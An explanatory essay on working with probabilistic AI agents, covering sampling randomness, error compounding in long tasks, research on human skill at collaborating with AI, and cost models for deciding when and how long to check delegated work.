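# Working with probabilistic AI systems and putting tacit expertise into words for delegation

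## What changes when a tool can give different answers

Most software that people use at work is deterministic. A calculator or a payroll program follows rules that someone specified and gives the same output for the same input. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a probabilistic AI system. It draws its output from a probability distribution, so the same request can give different results. Many people now use these models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as files, a browser or a command line.

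Delegation means giving another party a task and some freedom over how to do it, while remaining answerable for the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes it as assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting a job into parts. The person who delegates still has to supervise, which means setting the task, watching the work, checking the result and stepping in when needed. Delegation and supervision both draw on tacit knowledge, which a person uses in practice but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot.

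The amount of work that people can hand over to AI has grown quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures it with a "time horizon", which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes with 50% probability. METR updated its figures in November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites reporting by The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles about every 3.6 months. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that plausible errors in the human timings could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either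 direction but doubling times by less than 10%. AI has made less progress on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of them useful.

An agent that completes week-long tasks correctly only half the time may still be well worth using, as long as its user can tell the good results from the bad ones, even though nobody would buy a calculator with the same success rate.

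### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its score and T is the temperature. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being picked at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of picking the top-scoring token approaches 100%.

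The model also draws each token based on the text so far, including the tokens it has already drawn, so an early difference can change the rest of the answer. A model can therefore give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses this point to argue that such answers do not express beliefs.

A model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove variation. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round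 as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum slightly, and the order depended on how many requests, including other people's, the server was handling at that moment. When the engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers matched, but in a separate speed test the modified software took 42 seconds and the ordinary software took 26. Such rounding matters mainly when more than one next token is reasonably likely. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), run-to-run differences were negligible for token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

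A tool can give different answers of similar quality. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write test cases for 43 software requirements, and repeated the task three times because the model gave users no temperature setting. The test cases could change from run to run, but the success rate stayed close to 96%.

### Three properties that people run together

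When people call an AI system "probabilistic" or "unpredictable", they may mean that its output varies between runs, that it learned its behaviour from training data instead of following rules someone wrote, or that its reliability differs across tasks that look alike. Language models have all three properties, but each can occur without the others, and each requires a different precaution. The four cases below illustrate the differences.

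| Case | Same output for the same input? | Did someone write the rules? | Even reliability on similar tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet with a wrong formula | Yes | Yes | Yes, the same error throughout |
| Dice simulation | No | Yes | Yes, with known odds |
| Language model at temperature zero | Nearly | No | No |
| Human assistant | No | No | Partly |

A spreadsheet formula that leaves out the last row of a column gives the same wrong total every time. Determinism doesn't make the formula correct, but it does make the error easy to fix, because one person can read the formula, find the fault and correct it once for every later use.

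The dice simulation shows that randomness alone causes the user little trouble. No one can predict a given throw, but anyone can work out from the simulation's written rules that two fair dice add up to seven one time in six. A language model has no such rules for calculating how often it will fail, so its users have to estimate the failure rate by trying it.

The model at temperature zero is the most instructive of the four, because a user might think that the setting makes it deterministic. Even if it did give identical answers to identical requests, it would still respond to changes of wording that make no difference to a person. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the older model gpt-4o-mini at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats, and in 57% when the experimenters altered the input. Those percentages count differences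 in text, which may be harmless. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured success instead. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two sets of agent tasks, then did the same with paraphrased requests, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Most models coped well with broken tools and failed connections, but many did worse on some of the paraphrases. An agent can therefore be consistent on identical requests and unreliable on reworded ones, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also points out. Getting the same answer five times at temperature zero shows that the answer is repeatable, but it is almost no evidence that the answer is right.

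Like a language model, a human assistant can give different answers on different days, follows no complete set of written rules and is better at some things than others. But an employer can ask the assistant for reasons, expect corrections to last and hold the assistant responsible for carelessness. An AI agent can't bear blame, so the person who delegates to it keeps all of the blame.

An AI agent's results can vary between runs of the same task as well as between tasks. METR's data contain repeated runs of the same AI on the same task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's observation that 83% of these sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. So a given agent tends to either succeed consistently at a given task or fail consistently. Rabanser and colleagues report low consistency of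 outcomes in every model they tested, but their measure gives a task 1 if all five runs agree and only 0.36 if one differs, so a low average is compatible with many tasks on which all runs agree. Both results leave room for some luck in each run, but METR's suggest that the larger unknown is often which tasks the agent can do, and repeating one task does not reveal that.

### Why long tasks fail more often

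Agents work in steps, and small error rates compound over many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task, then the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a twenty-step task about 82% of the time. At 95%, it does so about 36% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task can get before the chance of success falls to one half. The answer is ln(0.5)/ln(p), or about 14 steps at 95%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that looks trivial on single questions can therefore let an agent finish much longer tasks.

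Real agents do not follow the formula exactly, partly because they can correct themselves. A coding agent that runs its program, sees an error message and fixes the fault has made a mistake without failing the task. Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and inserted wrong answers into the history of earlier turns. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did later. Models that reason at length before answering ("thinking" models) were largely unaffected. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports an especially persistent version of the effect in Qwen3-8B, a small model run without such reasoning. The model had to number each record as it went. When the experimenter raised one number by ten, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct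 count came before each message, all 20 runs recovered, usually within one step.

Making a task longer can make its individual steps harder. Zhao gave two open reasoning models the same opening steps, sometimes as part of a task twice as long, and in all four experiments accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version. A good part of the drop seems to come from the longer lists in the request. Newer models have the problem too. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for working 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's scores on 13-step tasks were roughly a fifth of its scores on short ones. Its scores dropped much less when it ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's software for coding agents, so the results depend on both the model and the software around it.

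Researchers disagree about what these departures mean. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) argued that METR's results fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work, which would mean that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord abandoned this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), persuaded by Gus Hamilton's analysis, in which the risk fell as a task went on. Zhao objects that the data cannot show whether the risk falls within a task, because they mix easy and hard tasks. If half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per step and half carry a 1% risk, the average risk at the start is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have already failed and the average risk among the surviving tasks is about 2.2%, although no single task has become safer. Zhao's objection seems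 right, and it means that nobody can yet tell from success curves how well agents recover from their mistakes.

For someone delegating work, the more pressing problem is that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to high reliability. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. Ord notes that at 99%, two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

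### What ten good results show

Suppose a user tries an agent on ten tasks and all ten succeed. If its true failure rate were f, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − f)¹⁰. With a failure rate of 26%, this comes to about 5%. Ten successes in ten trials are therefore still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an agent that fails about one time in four. A hundred successes in a hundred bring the limit down to about 3%, and it takes some 300 without a failure to reach 1%. A single success, taken by itself, is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. (These are one-sided limits. Published intervals are often two-sided and a little wider: Serval gives an upper end of 17% for no failures in 20 runs, where the one-sided limit would be 14%.)

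In practice, few users start from complete ignorance, and published test results or experience with similar work can justify more confidence than ten trials alone. But the calculation can also overstate how much confidence the trials justify, because it assumes that they are independent and resemble the work to come. Ten runs of one request mostly give information about that request. Since an agent's runs on one task tend to agree, they may be little better than a single trial as evidence about the next task. Ten different tasks from the user's own files, worded as colleagues would word them, are a much better sample.

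With a deterministic tool, a tester checks the rules and a few awkward inputs, and whatever passes will pass again. With an agent, the tester samples runs to estimate a success rate, and the estimate can go out of date when the supplier changes the model or the software around it. Which rate to report depends on how the agent will be used. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each run, the chance of at least one success in five runs is 99.999%, but the chance that all five succeed is only 59%. The first figure is useful to a person who can pick the best of five drafts, while someone who lets the agent answer customers unattended needs the second.

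Agents that could flag their own likely failures would save users a great deal of trouble. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. In recent models, the ratings match average success much better than they used to, but on GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks, they have become no better at separating successes from failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help users decide which results to check. Even a well-measured success rate doesn't tell them which to check. Much of the skill of working with such systems is calibrated reliance, which means accepting output when it is likely to be right and checking or rejecting it when it is not.

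## The ability to work with AI and how it differs from skill at the task

Calibrated reliance may be a distinct skill, or it may just be ordinary competence applied to AI. An accountant may catch errors in an AI's accounts because she knows accounting, and a person with high general ability may write better requests because of that ability. If working with AI draws only on general ability and domain expertise (knowledge of the task's subject), people should rank in nearly the same order with an AI as they do alone. If the order changes substantially and consistently, something else must be contributing. Collaborative ability is how well a person performs with an AI system, estimated separately from how well they perform alone.

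If the ability to work with AI is distinct from skill at the task, an employer's best accountant may not be the best person to supervise an AI that does the accounts, and more training in accounting won't change that.

### What the ability might consist of

Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, working with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposed four competencies: Delegation, Description, Discernment and Diligence. Anthropic's *AI Fluency*, a glossary for learners, splits each into three parts. For example, a manager might want to know what is in 200 customer complaints. Under Delegation, she works out what she needs to know, considers what the available AI systems do well, and chooses to have an AI sort the complaints while she decides on refunds. Under Description, she specifies the product (a table for her director), the process (read each complaint in full before choosing a category)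 and the AI's conduct (ask when a complaint fits nowhere). Under Discernment, she judges the same three things afterwards: the table, the reasoning behind it and how the AI behaved. Under Diligence, she chooses the system carefully, tells her director that an AI did the sorting, and vouches for the result. Anthropic has since counted some of these behaviours in real conversations for its AI Fluency Index.

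An academic list looks much the same. Alenezi (2026), in *Educating the Agentic Engineer*, proposes five "pillars" for engineers who direct AI agents.

| Dakan and Feller | Closest pillar in Alenezi | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Orchestration and delegation | Alenezi adds the coordination of several agents |
| Description | Intent specification and problem framing | Alenezi includes acceptance criteria, the stated conditions an output must meet to count as done |
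| Discernment | Verification, validation and critical evaluation | Alenezi includes the design of tests |
| Diligence | Ethical governance and accountability | Alenezi adds bias, privacy and regulation |
| No counterpart | Adaptive self-directed learning | Keeping the other four up to date as AI changes |

Alenezi drew on five fields of research, from engineering education to human factors, and included a claim in the framework only if at least two of them supported it. But Alenezi alone judged the sources, and has not tested the framework on students. Other definitions are shorter. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes "AI Interaction Competence" as a set of practical habits, including writing precise requests and checking the output.

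The agreement between the lists shows that people who think about working with AI notice the same activities, but not that these activities make up one ability or that someone could be good at them without knowing the subject of the task. Discernment in particular might be little more than domain expertise.

The case for a separate skill is stronger for Description. Alenezi cites an experiment on beginners whose requests for computer code had failed. Replacing their informal wording with the correct technical terms rarely made the requests work. Success depended on whether the request included enough information, such as the inputs, the expected outputs and the unusual cases. Students who got stuck kept rewording their requests without adding information. They seem to have misjudged what they needed to tell the model, which is a different problem from a poor vocabulary.

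### Measuring it apart from skill at the task

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tested whether the people who do best alone also do best with AI. They used ChatBench, an existing dataset in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine more with a chatbot. The experimenters chose the chatbot at random from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model from Meta. Each correct answer earned ten cents. The dataset holds 11,008 answers to 396 questions.

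A high raw score may reflect skill at working with AI or just easy questions. To separate the two, Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a model from educational testing that gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty. The chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + exp(difficulty − ability)), so it is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. The researchers estimated each person's ability separately for working alone and working with AI, and let each question's difficulty change when AI was available. This model was clearly better at predicting answers left out of the fitting than a model with one ability per person.

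People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right, while GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama alone got 39%. After allowing for difficulty and ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that Llama raised people's accuracy by 16 percentage points and GPT-4o by 24, though the margins of error overlap. People working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. Llama's result is more surprising, because it helped people despite scoring lower on its own than the typical participant. Riedl and Weidmann also estimate that people went from a right answer to a wrong one on 12.3% of tasks with Llama and 8.6% with GPT-4o, and from wrong to right on 25% and 29%.

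The correlation between solo ability and collaborative ability was 0.34. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other predicts, which here is about 12%. But three questions give only a rough measure of anyone's solo ability. Among participants who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64, which gives a share of 41%. At the top of the margin of error, 0.79, the share is 62%, so Riedl and Weidmann conclude that solo ability leaves at least 38% of the variation in collaborative ability unexplained. The correlation of 0.64 is safer to use than 0.34, and it suggests that people who are strong alone are usually strong with AI too, but that a good part of collaborative ability depends on other factors.

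That other part could simply be a greater readiness to copy the AI, which helps whenever the AI is usually right. To test this, Riedl and Weidmann separated the questions that the AI could solve alone from those it could not. People improved even on the questions that the AI could not solve, and those who collaborated well on one set tended to collaborate well on the other (a correlation of 0.80, with a margin from 0.53 to 0.96). Copying also can't explain the results on questions that both the person and the AI would probably have got wrong alone. On these, the pairs scored 4.6 points higher than they would have by always taking the answer of whichever partner was more accurate on that question.

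Riedl and Weidmann found a different pattern when people could not talk to the AI. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which 1,621 people classified the sentiment of texts or solved logic problems. Those with AI help saw a recommendation and an explanation, but could not reply. On average, they did better than either people or the AI alone. But almost all the gain came from deferring to the AI when it was right. Those with AI help did worse than people without it on every item the AI got wrong, and they achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain possible for someone who always knew whose answer to take.

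Participants in that experiment differed almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their own judgment. Someone who seems to work well with an accurate AI may therefore just be deferential, and would seem to work badly with an AI that errs more often. Conversation may well explain the difference between the two datasets, because a user who can ask questions can find errors. But the datasets also differ in their tasks, models and participants, so comparing them doesn't settle the question.

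These effect sizes will not carry over to current work. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are old models, and a recent one would probably answer most of the questions correctly without help, leaving little for a person to add. Multiple-choice questions also state the problem completely and cap the score, so the best participants have little room to improve. The cap partly explains why differences in ability were 59% smaller with AI than without. The finding that the two abilities are distinct will probably hold up longer than the percentages, but nobody has yet repeated the analysis with agents that work for hours on a loosely defined task.

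### Inferring what the AI knows

Riedl and Weidmann tested whether theory of mind, the capacity to work out what someone else knows and intends, helps explain the ability to collaborate with AI. Earlier research had found that it predicts how much a person contributes to a human team. With an AI, it might mean realising that the model does not have last week's meeting notes and pasting them in. The researchers had several language models score users' messages for signs of theory of mind. Users with higher scores did better with AI, but the link between these scores and how well users did alone was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Scores also varied for the same user, and the AI's responses tended to be better on questions where the user showed more perspective-taking than usual.

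The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the two abilities differ. The estimated extra benefit of theory of mind when working with AI was 0.65 units, with a margin from 0.02 to 1.26, which only just excludes zero. A narrower definition gave a clearer result, but the measure is hard to check because individual human raters barely agreed when they scored the same conversations. A simpler explanation is also possible, because the scores come from the users' own prompts, and a prompt with the right information in it will get a better answer whatever its writer was thinking. The link grew stronger when Riedl and Weidmann controlled for the length, spelling and complexity of the prompts, but they accept that their data can't establish a cause. Both explanations lead to much the same advice for someone trying to improve, which is to work out what information the model lacks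 and supply it.

If the ability to work with AI rests on understanding a partner, it may be the same skill people use to work with each other. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, compared how well the same people lead humans and AI agents. Each of 249 leaders directed six teams of three people and six teams of three agents built on GPT-4o. The teams solved puzzles such as diagnosing a faulty machine. Every member held some clues that the others lacked, and followers could talk only to the leader. The leader had to draw out the clues, discard the irrelevant ones and assign probabilities to five possible answers. Because the experimenters assigned human followers to leaders at random, they could estimate how much each leader contributed.

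People who led humans well also tended to lead AI agents well, with a correlation of 0.67, or 0.81 after correction for measurement error. The corrected correlation was still 0.69 after Weidmann and colleagues controlled for typing speed, fluid intelligence and individual skill at similar puzzles. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, while those one standard deviation below solved 10%. The better leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams, but did not write more words. Positive language was associated with better results in human teams but had no robust link to results in AI teams.

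Much of the skill of directing AI agents may have nothing to do with AI itself. But the puzzles tested only some of what a supervisor does. The agents stood in for human followers, and leaders had to get information out of them. Leaders didn't delegate work and then check it for plausible mistakes, and that checking is much of the effort of supervising a real agent. A manager who is good at drawing out colleagues has an advantage with AI, but may still be poor at checking what it produces.

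### Domain expertise in real coding sessions

In ordinary work, unlike on a multiple-choice test, the user has to decide what the problem is, so domain expertise should count for more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In an average session, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

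Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and which of the two tended to correct the other. The ratings measure expertise in the task at hand, not over a career, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can specify which reconciliation rules a Python program must enforce and notices the month-end case it gets wrong.

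Anthropic's strictest measure, "verified success", requires Claude to judge that the user achieved their aim and to find at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes that match the request, or explicit confirmation from the user. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. These figures compare sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad occupational group. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit.

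Expertise seems to help most when something goes wrong. In sessions with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic points out that experts run into trouble less often and on harder problems, so the two groups were recovering from different difficulties.

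Experts also get more work out of each instruction. A typical novice prompt leads Claude to take about five actions, and a typical expert prompt about twelve. But most of that gap reflects differences in the work. With controls for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale adds about 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, the increase is roughly 40%, compared with about 140% in the raw figures.

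The same model rates both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, which is a serious weakness. When a session goes well, the model may overrate the user's expertise. The definitions also overlap, since asking Claude to run tests counts as evidence of expertise and passing those tests counts as evidence of success. Some of the link between expertise and success could therefore come from how Anthropic measured them.

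Anthropic's checks address only part of this. Automatic logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that its classifier labelled as writing or changing code, but that supports the labels for the type of work, not those for expertise. Anthropic also reports agreement with a stronger model, but both models could share the same bias. The figures for abandoned sessions are more persuasive, because they depend partly on a count of lines of code, and novices do much worse on them. Expertise probably does help, but the size of the effect will stay uncertain until someone tests people's knowledge of the subject before the session.

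Even a perfectly accurate rating would not show which kind of skill it had measured. Giving precise directions and catching errors are signs of domain expertise, but they are also what Dakan and Feller call Description and Discernment. Unlike Riedl and Weidmann's work, the Claude Code study therefore can't separate subject knowledge from collaborative ability, and it does not contradict their findings.

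Comparing occupations avoids some of this difficulty, because the classifier inferred a user's occupation from file names, documents and vocabulary. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than software workers. Managers may be good at giving instructions, or they may just confirm more often that they got what they wanted, which counts as a hard sign of success. A lawyer's script may also be simpler than an engineer's, and these percentages don't adjust for that. Still, if knowing the problem matters more than knowing how to program, one would expect a small gap.

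### Whether people can learn it

People who have used Claude for longer get better results from it. Anthropic's Economic Index report *Learning curves* (2026) used conversations from February 2026 to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, again as judged by Claude. Among people doing the same narrow task, the gap fell to about 3 points. With further controls for the model, the type of use and the country, it was about 4.

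Practice is one explanation, since longer-standing users go back and forth with Claude more and are less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction. But early adopters may have been more capable to begin with. People who signed up a year ago and got poor results have also probably left, so the data include mainly those for whom Claude worked. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities. Its controls compare similar tasks, but the people doing them may still differ. Showing that users learn would require following the same people over time, including those who quit.

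Randomised trials of training avoid the selection problem. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, gave 164 law students an exam on spotting the legal issues in a case. Some had no AI, some could use a language model, and some could use it after about ten minutes of training. Access without training did not improve performance. Students with training scored 0.27 grade points (about a third of a letter grade) higher than those with access alone, and 41% of them used the model, compared with 26% of those with access alone.

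Chen and Bao's estimates suggest that the training worked mainly by getting more students to use the model, and did less for those who would have used it anyway, though the margins of error are wide. There is some reason to doubt this, because if the whole gain had come from the extra 15% of students who used the model, they would have had to improve by an average of 1.8 grade points, or about two letter grades. The true effect is probably smaller than 0.27 grade points, or the training also helped in some other way. Either way, the trial is better evidence that a short lesson gets reluctant students to use the model than that it builds skill.

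A larger experiment at Gap, the clothing retailer, was less encouraging. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) studied 388 employees who all had Microsoft's Copilot. Before an individual writing task, half received ordinary instruction in the software and half learned to treat it as a "thought partner", by giving it context and refining its answers over several exchanges. The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 points out of 20 and the other group 17.3, a difference that chance could easily explain. More of the thought-partner group got full marks (77% against 62%), but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing that most documents got the maximum score. More than half of the thought-partner group handed in nothing, compared with 37% of the other group, so the people who finished may not be typical.

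The same experiment tested a compulsory procedure for pairs, who had to meet online, talk through a plan and then have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. These pairs scored 10.7 out of 22, against 15.6 for pairs who worked as they liked. Some of that gap is an artefact, because the AI grader favoured long documents and the pairs with the procedure worked in the afternoon, while the others worked in the morning. Many pairs also could not connect with each other online. But the gap remained significant after the researchers adjusted for length, and it seems too large for afternoon tiredness to explain. Telling people exactly how to work with AI can evidently make them worse at it, at least when the procedure is clumsy.

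General training in reasoning might also improve people's ability to work with AI. In OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), researchers at Bocconi University gave more than 1,000 first-year students a marketing problem. Some students had ChatGPT, some had training in causal reasoning that did not mention AI, some had both and some had neither. ChatGPT raised scores by almost a full point on a five-point scale. The training led students to produce a wider range of ideas, a benefit ChatGPT did not provide, but it did not raise scores, with or without ChatGPT.

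None of these three experiments estimated collaborative ability before and after training, so none could show that training improved it. People can learn to use AI more, perhaps from a short lesson, but whether they can learn to use it better is still mostly a guess. A trial now under way, *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot*, should help answer this because it randomly assigns students to no AI, AI alone, AI with training, or AI with training and incentives to use it to complement their own effort. It is due to end on December 18, 2026.

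## Deciding what to delegate and how much to check

Even someone who works well with AI has to decide which tasks to delegate and how closely to check the results. Both decisions depend on how often the AI gets such tasks wrong, how likely the person is to notice, and how much harm an unnoticed mistake would do.

### Delegation, tools and advice

Delegation differs from using a tool or taking advice because the other party both does the task and decides part of how to do it. Suppose a bookkeeper has to match 200 payments to invoices. If she writes a spreadsheet formula to compare the amounts, she is using a tool, because the formula specifies exactly how to compare them. If she asks a chatbot how to record a part-payment and then makes the entry herself, she is taking advice. If she tells an agent to match the payments and correct the ledger, she is delegating, because the agent will decide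 how to record each part-payment. She may never see most of those decisions.

When someone asks an AI for advice, a mistake does harm only if she acts on it, so she has a chance to spot it as she works. When she delegates the work, she has to set time aside to look for mistakes. Delegation is also a matter of degree. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, for example, users made most of the planning decisions themselves.

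### The expected cost of delegating

A simple formula gives the average cost of delegating a task and checking the result:

cost = I + V + (1 − p)[cR + (1 − c)L]

Here I is the time it takes to instruct the AI, V is the time it takes to check the result, and p is the chance that the result is acceptable. If the result is not acceptable, the person catches the problem with probability c and spends R redoing the work. Otherwise the error goes unnoticed and causes a loss L. I, V, R and L are all in minutes, so L is the time needed to repair the damage, or its equivalent in money.

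Suppose the bookkeeper can write a monthly report herself in 120 minutes. Instructing an AI takes her 15 minutes and checking its report takes 20. The AI's report is acceptable 85% of the time, her check catches 80% of the bad ones, and redoing a bad one takes 120 minutes. If an error that slips through wastes 300 minutes, delegating with a check takes 15 + 20 + 0.15 × (0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 300) = 58.4 minutes on average. Without a check, V and c are both zero and the average is 15 + 0.15 × 300 = 60 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for an error that wastes 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours.

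| | Error costs 300 minutes | Error costs 6,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate without a check | 60 | 915 |
| Delegate with a 20-minute check | 58.4 | 229.4 |
| Do it herself, with no errors | 120 | 120 |
| Do it herself, with errors 3% of the time | 129 | 300 |

The check saves less than two minutes when errors do little damage and more than 11 hours when they do a lot. In general, a check is worth making when (1 − p)c(L − R) exceeds V. Very small tasks may not be worth delegating. If the report took the bookkeeper only 30 minutes, the 35 minutes of instructing and checking would take longer than doing the work. Tomašev and colleagues make the same point about short, predictable tasks with little at stake.

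When an error means 6,000 minutes of lost time, whether the bookkeeper should delegate depends on how often she makes mistakes herself. If she errs 3% of the time, doing the work herself takes 300 minutes on average, including time lost to errors, and delegation is again the better choice. Ignoring her mistakes would make it look worse. In this example, delegated work also has a 3% chance of containing an error she misses (0.15 × 0.2), so the two options carry the same risk and delegation saves 70.6 minutes however much time an error loses. If she erred only 1% of the time, doing the work herself would take 180 minutes on average and she should keep the task.

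*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) makes the same comparison with measured results from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave business consultants a task they expected GPT-4 to handle badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 24.5 more errors per hundred tasks, so AI was worth using only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. GPT-4 is an old model, but the calculation works for any model.

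### Choosing how long to check

The bookkeeper can also choose how long to check. Lijo assumes that checking for V minutes finds an existing error with probability 1 − exp(−V/k), where k is the average time it takes to find one. This formula comes from the theory of searching for hidden objects. If 20 minutes catches 80% of errors, k is about 12.4 minutes. The best checking time is then k × ln[(1 − p)(L − R)/k], or zero if that is negative.

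For the bookkeeper, this comes to about 10 minutes of checking when an error would lose her 300 minutes, and 53 minutes when it would lose her 6,000. With the longer check, delegating the high-stakes report comes to about 98 minutes, which is less than the 120 minutes she would need to do it herself even if she never made a mistake. Most of the 229 minutes in the table therefore came from checking too briefly.

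This also means that a better AI makes the work faster but not more accurate, unless its errors become so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile. Someone who checks for the best length of time lets errors through at a rate of k/(L − R), which does not depend on p. When an error results in a loss of 6,000 minutes, the bookkeeper lets one through in about 0.2% of reports whether the AI fails 15% of the time or 5%, but she spends less time checking the better AI.

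All this assumes that a person who looks for long enough will find any error, which is often false. If one in ten of the AI's errors were ones the bookkeeper could not recognise, these would remain in 1.5% of reports however long she checked. At 6,000 minutes per error, she would lose an average of 90 minutes per report to them.

### When the estimates are wrong

For a new task, nobody knows p, and one good result is weak evidence of it. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four AI models, each set up in three ways, on six kinds of document work from financial services. Of the 72 combinations, 57 got at least one case completely right, but only 32 met a stricter standard that included 99% accuracy over repeated runs of every case. One model scored 93% across all the work but 32% at reconciling account balances. About half the time, it correctly guessed whether a balance was wrong,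 but it was much worse at working out by how much. A demonstration that tested only whether balances were wrong could easily have made the model look competent.

Trusting the AI too much usually does more harm than trusting it too little. Suppose the bookkeeper's AI fails on 15% of the high-stakes reports. If she believes it fails on 3%, she checks too little and loses about 30 minutes per report on average. If she believes it fails on 75%, she checks too much but loses only about 10 minutes. Too much trust is also harder to notice because it makes the work look faster.

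Lijo tested this with an AI model as the checker. The model reviewed short financial summaries with nine figures to look up, and 30% of the summaries contained a planted error. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it missed no errors. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures and missed an error in 22.5% of the summaries. People may react less mechanically, since the instructions stated the cost of each lookup and each missed error.

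A long record of good results can justify dropping checks, but it has to be very long when the stakes are high. In the bookkeeper's high-stakes case, a 20-minute check is worth making if the AI fails more than about 0.43% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below that, she would need about 700 reports of the same kind with no failures.

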